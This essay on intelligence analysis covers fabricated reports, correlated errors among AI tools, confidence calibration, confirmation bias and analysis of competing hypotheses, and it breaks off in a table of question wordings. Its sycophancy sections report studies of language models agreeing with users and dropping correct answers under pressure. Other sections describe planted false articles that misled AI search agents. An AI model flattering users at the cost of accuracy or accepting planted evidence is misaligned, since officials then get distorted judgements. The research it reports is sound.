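The effect of possible fabrication on a report's value is easy to calculate. Suppose a source that nobody has tampered with has a probability h = 0.8 of reporting an attack when the neighbour is preparing one, and a probability f = 0.02 of reporting one by honest mistake when the neighbour is not. The likelihood ratio for its report is then h/f = 0.8/0.02 = 40.

Now let c be the chance that the channel is carrying a fabrication that asserts the attack whatever the truth. If the neighbour is preparing an attack, the report can arrive because of the fabrication (probability c) or because the channel is clean and the source noticed (probability (1 − c)h). The same reasoning applies if there is no attack, with f in place of h. The likelihood ratio becomes

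((1 − c)h + c) / ((1 − c)f + c).

At c = 0.1, the ratio is 0.82 divided by 0.118, or about 6.9. A one-in-ten chance of fabrication reduces the report's strength as evidence by more than four-fifths, because a false report is now much more likely to come from fabrication than from honest error.

Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, before any report arrives. One report at c = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 6.9, giving 6.9 to 19, or about 27 percent. A second and third independent report each multiply the odds by 6.9 again.

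| Chance of fabrication (c) | Likelihood ratio | Attack probability after one report | After three independent reports | After three copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 68% | Over 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 27% | 95% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 13% | 52% | 13% |

An analyst who mistakes three copies for three sources would tell the minister 95 percent when the evidence supports 27.

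The ratio cannot exceed 1/c, since its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least c. At c = 0.1, even an agent who never missed an attack and never made a mistake would raise the probability only to 34 percent. Finding a second, separate channel helps far more than finding a better agent on the same one.

Confirmations are independent only if any fabrications, as well as the honest errors, are independent. A neighbour could deceive the clerk, the wiretap and the satellite in a single operation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such an operation controls all three channels and a 90 percent chance that all three are clean. The likelihood ratio for three agreeing reports is then (0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1), or 5.6, and the probability of an attack is 23 percent, lower than after a single report. Honest sources each miss one attack in five, so all three would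 report a real attack only about half the time, but a deceiver can make them agree every time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) refers to this effect as the "paradox of unanimity".

The model's biggest weakness is that nobody knows c, because a service can count only the fabrications it has caught. The calculation can still show how high c must be to change the conclusion. With three independent channels, an attack remains more likely than not until c reaches about 31 percent. It is easier for analysts to debate whether deception is that likely than to agree on a value for c. How probable an attack must be before ministers act is a separate question.

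In the model, c is also the same whether or not an attack is coming, but an adversary chooses when to deceive. A neighbour who is bluffing wants reports of an attack to get through, while one who plans a surprise attack wants no reports at all. In an extreme case, fabricated warnings might appear 90 percent of the time when no attack is coming and never when one is. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.8 divided by 0.902, slightly below 1, so a report of an attack would be weak evidence that none is coming. Because adversaries choose their timing, a low rate of deception in quiet years also gives little reason to expect a low rate in a crisis.

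### When several AI tools agree

If three AI tools have all read the same forged report, their agreement is no evidence either way about whether it is genuine, though it may reassure an official who puts the same question to each. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes such a case. Groups of AI agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge model that could see the original material.

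Models from different companies also make the same mistakes more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors.

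More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, for the three models. On a second, harder set of questions, the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71 percent.

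Forecasting real events is closer to judging whether a neighbour will attack than choosing between chatbot answers is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three companies' models estimate probabilities for 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation is an artefact, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two independent forecasters who always answered "60 percent" would have a correlation of 1. The models also date from about 2024. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it looks, though it points the same way as the other studies.

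Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, recommends that governments run several decision aids in parallel, train them differently and never feed one tool's output to another. A tool that reads another's conclusion is hardly a separate check. Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee that the tools were trained differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how far their raw text shared patterns that a compression program could exploit. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. A buyer could use a similar test to choose a second tool, but even the least similar pairs failed together more than would be expected by chance.

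A second model is still worth running because it may catch a random error by the first, perhaps a misread cargo manifest. Disagreement between the two is a good reason to open the original document. If they agree, that should add little confidence, and the agreement should never be counted as another source.

### Counting independent origins

A tool can do some of the tracing automatically, most reliably by following the records. If every item carries the identifier of the report it came from, as ODNI's citation rules encourage, a program can trace each item back to one with no parent. Two items that lead back to the same one share an origin. The identifiers have to come from the service's own files, not the item's text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing authenticates the claim,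 so a forger could write in a second source.

When there are no more records to check, software can compare the texts. Metales and colleagues tried two methods. The first breaks each article into runs of five words and measures how many runs two articles share. It linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. The second lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later report and calculates what share of them is new. If less than 40 percent is new, the program treats the report as a copy.

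This second test caught 91 percent of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. It still caught 74 percent when the rewriting model added invented details. But it caught only 17 percent of articles that journalists had written from a common source, because journalists add material of their own. It would probably also miss an ally's reworked version of the clerk's report.

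Removing copied reports helps even when the detection of copies is imperfect. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real news articles and showed each model only the earliest report from each group of copies. Before this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims. Afterward it accepted 9 percent when the copies were plain, 14 percent when they were rewritten and 34 percent when the rewrites included invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount on false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell by 10 points.

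Simply counting the groups works less well. If each copy has a 92 percent chance of being caught, a deceiver who sends ten has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one through as an apparently new source. An automatic count of origins is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the tool should display the doubtful cases separately. For the missile brigade, the display might look like this.

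| Item | Claim | Traced to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | Brigade left on Tuesday | Clerk |
| Ally's assessment | Brigade left on Tuesday | Clerk, through the liaison exchange |
| Newspaper story | Brigade on the move | Unnamed official; origin unresolved |
| Chatbot answer | Brigade on the move | The newspaper story |
| Satellite picture | Launchers in their sheds | Satellite; contradicts the others |

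The line above the table would then read "one known origin in support, one unresolved, one against", whereas a simple tally would show four reports to one. An ally may refuse to name its agent, but the two services could let a program compare coded identifiers and report only whether they match. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* sensibly calls for each AI agent that passes summaries to other agents to record which fragments support its conclusion and which connections it added itself.

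Tracing can find copied reports, but it doesn't detect sources that agree on a lie and report it separately, each in its own words. Metales and colleagues had no solution to this problem. If the neighbour's security service controls both the clerk and a second agent, the tool will correctly trace their reports to two people and display two origins. Someone who knows the agents has to ask whether one adversary could control both.

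## Stating likelihood and confidence

Checking sources rarely removes all doubt about a report, so analysts have to tell ministers how much doubt is left. They use two measures. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or an event will happen. Analytic confidence is how sound the basis for that estimate is, and it indicates how easily new information could change the estimate.

Suppose analysts have no current source near a missile brigade. They know only that it stayed in its barracks during eight of the last ten crises, so they put the chance that it will stay there this time at 80 percent. The likelihood is high but the confidence is low, and one clear satellite picture could move the estimate to 10 percent or 98. If they had reached the same 80 percent from a trusted agent, several intercepts and daily pictures, another picture would probably change little. A minister who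 hears only "80 percent" cannot tell these situations apart, and the difference matters because when confidence is low it may be worth waiting a few hours for the picture.

### The American and British probability scales

The US and UK governments have each defined the usual probability words for their analysts. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* gives the American definitions, and the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British ones, known as the Probability Yardstick.

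| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
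| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to under 100% |

"Unlikely" covers 25 percentage points on the American scale but only 10 on the British one. A 42 percent chance of attack is "unlikely" in an American assessment but a "realistic possibility" in a British one, so a minister who reads both may think the allies disagree.

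The British ranges also have gaps between them, including one around 50 percent. In the earlier example of three independent reports, each with a 30 percent chance of fabrication, the probability of an attack came to 52 percent. An American analyst would call that a "roughly even chance". A British analyst would have to choose between a term for less than 50 percent and a term for more than 50 percent.

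The UK Government prefers words because a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise when most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. It also wants to stop analysts writing that something "might happen", which sounds like a judgement but does not tell the reader how likely it is. When a feed is contaminated, the bigger danger is that the estimate behind the word is wrong. Mistaking copies of a report for separate sources, as in the earlier example, can turn "unlikely" into "almost certain" on both scales.

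### Confidence ratings

British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as High, Moderate or Low, using three criteria. The first is the information base, meaning the sources behind the judgement. The second is analytical rigour, meaning how well the analysts have examined that information, for instance whether anyone seriously considered that a source might be a double agent. The third is the complexity and volatility of the subject, so a judgement about a brigade that can move overnight would score worse than one about a shipyard. Analysts add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

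A good deception could raise the confidence rating, because sources that one deceiver controls tend to agree more than honest ones do. Unless analysts ask who could have arranged the agreement, they may give their highest rating to a judgement that the neighbour wanted them to reach.

The American system also has undefined confidence levels. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, the American agencies' own college, attributes much of the confusion to the lack of definitions in ICD 203 (released by ODNI, 2024). Most agencies agreed to use high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, and only some considered the potential for deception. A reader therefore could not tell from "high confidence" alone whether analysts had considered the possibility of planted reports. The paper also mentions an apparent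 habit of rating most products "moderate".

Senior readers complained about assessments that mixed likelihood with confidence, and since 2015 ODNI has forbidden analysts to state both in the same sentence. According to the university's paper, the confusion continued, partly because the same factors affect both. In the paper's example, which uses two invented countries, analysts can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this, but it would be nonsense to write that it will "almost certainly" invade and that they have low confidence.

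As the arithmetic of fabrication showed, doubt about a source lowers the likelihood, so weak evidence should not produce an "almost certainly". Low confidence therefore means that the estimate may change, and a minister who lowers the probability again because of it counts the same doubt twice.

### How readers understand probability words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes an earlier synthesis of 20 studies in which people gave numbers for 52 probability expressions. Different groups broadly agreed on most of the expressions. The notable exception was "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50 percent. Readers also interpret negative words such as "unlikely" less consistently than positive ones.

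Adding numbers to likelihood terms helps if readers cannot avoid seeing them. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American terms on 924 people in an online experiment. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. With the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to 66 percent, which still left a third of interpretations outside the official ranges. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note did not help much. An explanation of the scale on an assessment's inside cover therefore probably reaches very few readers.

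Analysts have trouble with these expressions too. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review from an American national laboratory, cites an experiment in which intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences in wording than to differences in a visual display, but their responses to both were inconsistent.

Language models rank probability words in the right order but tend to assign them higher numbers than people do. The 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested rated "possible" at 51 percent on average, compared with 37 percent for people, and most also rated "unlikely" higher than people do. When the researchers had models turn a number into a word and the word back into a number, a few did no better than chance. They also cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement the model treated as true. A tool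 that converts an ally's "unlikely" into a percentage should look it up in the official table.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one along with the answer. This works with any model, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that the figure may be rhetoric the model learned from text. Figures from small models are especially uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

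Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often it gives the same answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 16 attempts in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* If 14 of the 16 answers are that the brigade has left, the score is 88 percent. This takes 16 times as much computation as a single answer, which may matter when a tool handles thousands of reports an hour.

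Developers can also read the model's internal probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so someone with access to those numbers can see whether "left" was much more probable than "stayed" or only slightly more. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds, deeper in the network, a well-calibrated signal of whether the answer is correct, but the model's stated confidence hardly follows it. Suppliers of commercial models often withhold the internal numbers, so a government would have to ask for them in the contract.

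These methods use only the model and the text it is given. If all 16 attempts draw on the same forged report, they will probably agree, and the score will be close to 100 percent.

### Calibration when the documents are genuine

A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. The best recent models come fairly close on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer scores only 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 percent would average 0.1875.

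Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question and internet access. Five of the models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, scored 0.367. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a low score does not prove good calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, though in a crisis tool underconfidence is safer than overconfidence.

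Searching through documents is closer to an analyst's work, and the results vary more on this task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions whose answers were scattered through a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant. The documents contained no planted falsehoods. When GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 percent or more, its stated confidence averaged 98 percent, and it was right 81 percent of the time. In the same band, Claude Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 94 percent, and it was right 89 percent of the time.

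The real gaps are probably smaller, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format. None of the six models declined to answer, and across the six, 72 percent of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. That share fell to about half after a provisional regrading.

An average can also hide large errors in some confidence bands. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on logical proofs was off by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was under 1 point in its highest confidence band but 50 points in another. A buyer should ask for the error in each band, particularly those in which officials would act.

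### Calibration when the documents are false

A false document can sharply reduce a model's accuracy without changing its confidence. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built a small imitation of the internet with about 15,500 articles on invented subjects, and had models search it to answer questions. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. All the true articles remained available, and the models could search without limit and were instructed to be sceptical and compare sources.

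GPT-5 answered 65 percent of the questions correctly without the false article and 18 percent with it. Its stated confidence stayed high, and its searches and page views per question rose only from 6.5 to 6.6. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98 to 93 percent, though they were tested on only 50 questions.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The one false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study, and called the correct figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read only that article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

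All the models in this experiment came from OpenAI, and GPT-5 was the newest, so today's models may well do better. But other studies show the same pattern. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a correct passage and two false ones that contradicted it. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same while their accuracy fell further below it. Adding irrelevant passages even raised their confidence. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), one model answered 91.5 percent of a set of questions correctly from memory, but only 42 percent when given misleading text, despite being told to treat the text with scepticism.

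Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models to rely on their training data when passages conflicted. That is sensible for questions about history or geography, but it would not help with a question about where a brigade is this morning, because the training data would not contain the answer.

Models can be good at judging whether their documents contain an answer. Zhou and colleagues gave models of about 7 billion parameters ten passages per question and measured confidence by repeated sampling. On their English questions, the Brier score was 0.026 (excellent) when one of the passages contained the answer and 0.192 (poor) when none did. But a forged report also contains an answer, so a model can be well calibrated about what its documents contain and still be wrong about the world.

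The correction is simple if someone can estimate the chance of forgery. Suppose a tool gives a 95 percent probability that the brigade has left, and such figures have proved accurate with genuine reports. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that the report behind this answer is forged and that, if it is, there is only a 5 percent chance that the brigade has left. The probability is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68 percent, so "almost certain" becomes "likely". The 30 percent estimate has to come from the report's provenance and from people who know the source.

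### How users respond to stated uncertainty

Showing people a model's uncertainty changes their behaviour, though often not in the way a designer would want. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model whose answers were wrong half the time. Some participants saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. Others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

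The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the step-by-step scores did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the step-by-step scores also checked less on the web, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. No format reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the researchers did not select them for quality, so better scores might have helped more.

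Earlier experiments suggest one reason for the poor results. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted more recommendations when the AI's confidence was high than when it was low, but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In an intelligence service, a question with a low score would go to an analyst, whose only evidence may be the same doubtful report.

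A tool's wording also affects how much people trust its answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a finding that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging lowered acceptance without making people more accurate. If a tool hedges everything, officials may discount a real warning along with the false ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which long explanations instead raised confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

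Dreslin and Baweja cite research in favour of having a tool explain why it is unsure. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they reported relying on the AI. People were more confident when the AI was more certain. How professional analysts would react is largely unknown. Dreslin and Baweja had planned to interview analysts but had not begun when they published their review.

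### One rating for a tool's reliability

An AI tool can come with pages of figures on error rates, precision, recall and the origin of its training data. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce these to two measures, the tool's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". This rating would help analysts choose a term from the Yardstick and write the confidence statement. The minister would normally see only the finished assessment.

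Giving only one rating would save busy people time, but it would hide the cause of the doubt, which determines what to do next. A "moderate" rating could result from a poor translation, which calls for another look at the original; an old satellite picture, which calls for a new one; or a suspect agent, which calls for a source that the neighbour does not control.

Hughes and colleagues reply that their presentation is layered, and that a technical annex would give those who ask the detail about the tool that the single rating leaves out. The layered format suited the officials in their trial exercise, whose knowledge of AI varied widely.

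The single rating would not help much with a forged report, because accuracy and consistency describe the tool's past performance and do not change when a forgery arrives. The rating reasonably summarizes the tool but not the feed. Doubts about the feed belong in the British confidence statement, which readers get without having to ask.

### A briefing line

For the missile brigade, a line that covers likelihood, confidence, origins and possible changes might read:

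> The missile brigade is unlikely (25–35%) to have left its barracks. Our confidence is low because the agent who reports a departure may be under hostile control, and the launchers in Wednesday's satellite picture may be dummies. We know of one independent source that supports a departure and one that contradicts it, and we have not traced where a newspaper story came from. Empty sheds in tonight's picture would make a departure likely.

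The likelihood and confidence are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires, and the percentage range follows the likelihood term in brackets. An American version would give the range as "20–45%". Software could fill in the number of origins and find the picture that contradicts the agent. Analysts should supply the percentage and the confidence rating, because a model's own score would leave out the possibility that the agent is lying.

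The line takes about half a minute to read aloud. If the minister has only ten seconds, the briefer could say, "Probably still there, but it's one agent against one picture, and tonight's picture could change that."

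## Confirmation bias and AI tools that agree with the user

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Even a carefully worded briefing may not change the mind of a minister who already expects an attack. Analysts have the same bias, and language models can make it worse because they tend to agree with their users.

### How an expectation affects the evidence

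Suppose the minister asks, "What do we have on the attack they're preparing?", which takes the attack for granted. A retrieval tool that matches documents to the question will return reports of fuel, movement and orders. A report that the brigade's officers have gone on leave matches the question less well, so the tool may leave it out, although the minister needs to see it.

People also check reports that support their view less carefully than reports that contradict it. Suppose a service has ten reports that point to an attack and ten that point away from it. Analysts who expect an attack study the contrary reports closely and reject six, but they only glance at the supporting reports and reject one. The balance is now nine to four in favor of an attack, even though the analysts had a reason for every rejection. Similarly, when a wall at Curveball's supposed laboratory site contradicted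 his account, analysts guessed that it was a temporary fake.

A claim that contradicts a lot of good evidence deserves more scrutiny than one that fits it. But if officials' expectations came from planted reports, they are more likely to believe the next planted report that fits those expectations. A deceiver who knows what a government fears only has to supply more reports that confirm the fear.

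### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships carried large quantities of weapons to Cuba. American analysts had to judge whether nuclear missiles that could reach the United States would follow. On 19 September the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that this was unlikely, because it would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". A spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

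The analysts had good reason to distrust reports of missiles. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review from the month after the missiles were discovered, counted 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all of them false or misreadings of something else. From mid-August, the CIA's current-intelligence office therefore had to check any report of missile-base construction with the government's photo interpreters before publishing it. It formally asked them about 25 reports over the next two months. Each time, the interpreters either found no missiles or had no suitable pictures of the place.

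A lack of pictures was no evidence against a report, because the gaps in coverage were where the ballistic missiles were to go. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles surrounded those areas, and the flights that the White House approved on 10 September had to avoid known anti-aircraft sites because officials were afraid of losing a plane. The first ballistic-missile equipment probably reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, about a week later.

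The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed with the estimate. In cables from the French Riviera, he wrote that he found it hard to explain such expensive defences unless they were there to hide something, perhaps medium-range missiles. The estimate's drafters thought the same defences showed that Moscow wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. Both explanations fitted the defences, so choosing between them required other evidence.

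Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, denied that its members had ignored evidence to protect a theory. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), he argued that only two or three of more than a thousand observations from people in Cuba should have changed anyone's mind, and that none of these arrived in time. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible report to 21 September, two days after the estimate.

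This is a fair answer to the charge of ignoring reports, but the estimate also depended on an assumption that Soviet leaders were cautious and knew how angry Americans were about Castro. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) finds no sign that anyone tested this assumption. There was some evidence against it. Lehman points out that Soviet crews had recently gone on submarine war patrols under nominal Indonesian command during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch, an unusual risk for Moscow. Analysts who read every report honestly can still be wrong if they never question the belief they use to interpret them.

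### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Smith recommends that analysts use a technique such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. Analysts list the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows. They rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent), then add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. The purpose is to make analysts look for evidence against the theory they favour.

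For the missile brigade, the ratings might be as follows.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk says the brigade left on Tuesday | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intercept mentions extra fuel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Satellite picture shows launchers in their sheds | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Driver says the brigade has orders to fire | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The extra fuel fits all three explanations equally well, so the analysts would remove that row. They would then ask what happens if an important item is false. Without the driver's claim, the total for an exercise improves from −3 to −1, and an exercise ranks above an attack. Since ACH does not count supporting evidence, a planted report can help an explanation only by counting against its rivals.

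The example also shows two weaknesses in the method. A bluff ranks first mainly because almost any evidence is compatible with a bluff. And the totals leave out history, such as the fact that the brigade stayed in its barracks in eight of the last ten crises.

### How the technique did in experiments

In the best-known trial, reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly divided 50 working British analysts into two groups and had one group learn ACH in a half-day session. Each analyst then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and twelve facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke.

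Nine of the 25 analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) chose the most probable tribe, as did 8 of 24 in the other group. Only 3 of the ACH users took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Nine ACH users also reached conclusions that did not match their own analysis, while none of the 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison did.

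Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for analysts who did not use ACH. But their probabilities were no more accurate. The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent, and software can make this adjustment automatically.

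The trial was a limited test of ACH as a remedy for confirmation bias. Only 4 of the 20 untrained analysts whose method was clear relied solely on supporting evidence, so there was little such bias to remove. Because the task supplied all four hypotheses, ACH could not help anyone think of a missing one. The task also involved no deception, because the analysts were told to assume that a truth serum had made the man's answers accurate.

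*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence more like real intelligence. In the experiment, 227 Canadian graduates read reports about criminal suspects from sources with letter and number grades. Those who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more consistent in their judgements than those who used no technique. The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy because the cases had no objectively correct answers.

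Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An analyst using ACH might therefore count copies of the clerk's report as separate sources.

The few favourable results are weak. According to Dhami and colleagues, a 2008 study by Paul Lehner and others found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in those with it. The study had only 24 participants. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2019 test by Martha Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce the bias at all.

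An AI tool could fill in an ACH table in seconds, but these results give little reason to think the answer would be better. The table may still be useful as a record, since a reviewer can see at once which item of evidence decided the ranking. Copies of one report should share a row, and the tool should show how often each explanation has been right in the past.

### Why language models agree with their users

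Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. It comes partly from how developers train chatbots. People compare the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers then train the model to produce more answers like those. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so the model learns to agree.

AI models sometimes change their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with tracing this to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early study by Perez and colleagues, which found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often.

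In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, which is not one of today's strongest models, under different standing instructions. The table shows three of the versions, each tested on three separate sets of questions.

| Instruction to the model | Agreed with the user's stated view (%) | Correct after a user pressed for a wrong answer (%) | Correct on neutral questions (%) |
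|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8 | 81.9 | 53.0 |
| None | 71.7 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| Put agreement first | 89.5 | 8.7 | 53.6 |

The questions in the first column had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about half the time. The instructions made almost no difference to accuracy on neutral questions, and the version that put agreement first did as well as the others until a user argued with it.

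In the pressure test the user was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would do well. But a minister who argues with a tool may have just read a new intercept. Naveed and Fain dealt with this sensibly by telling the accuracy-first version to change its position only if the user gave new evidence or a valid reason. That instruction may also have worked because it was specific, whereas a general request to avoid inaccuracies worsened most of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

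Users liked the more accurate version less. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the model. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version with no special instruction, and they found the accuracy-first version less respectful. It is unclear whether they disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it, because the instructions affected both.

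The evidence on whether sycophancy changes people's minds is mixed. In the same experiment, people changed their opinions in about 37 percent of discussions, with no clear difference between versions of the model. Confidence fell after 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4 percent with the uninstructed one, though the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

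Conversations in Naveed and Fain's experiment averaged fewer than four exchanges, and the uninstructed model was already quite agreeable, so the experiment may have missed an effect that builds up over weeks. The trust ratings are a more immediate problem, because an official who can choose between two tools may well choose the one that agrees more often.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

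A leader can influence an AI tool's answer just by stating an opinion. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and even more so when the statement was in the first person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that, in a 2025 study of seven model families, a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 64 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 47 to 95 percent, and those models are now old.

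Here are three ways to ask about the missile brigade.

| Wording | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| "I'm convinced they're about to attack. Set out the evidence." | States the user's belief in the first person and asks for one side |
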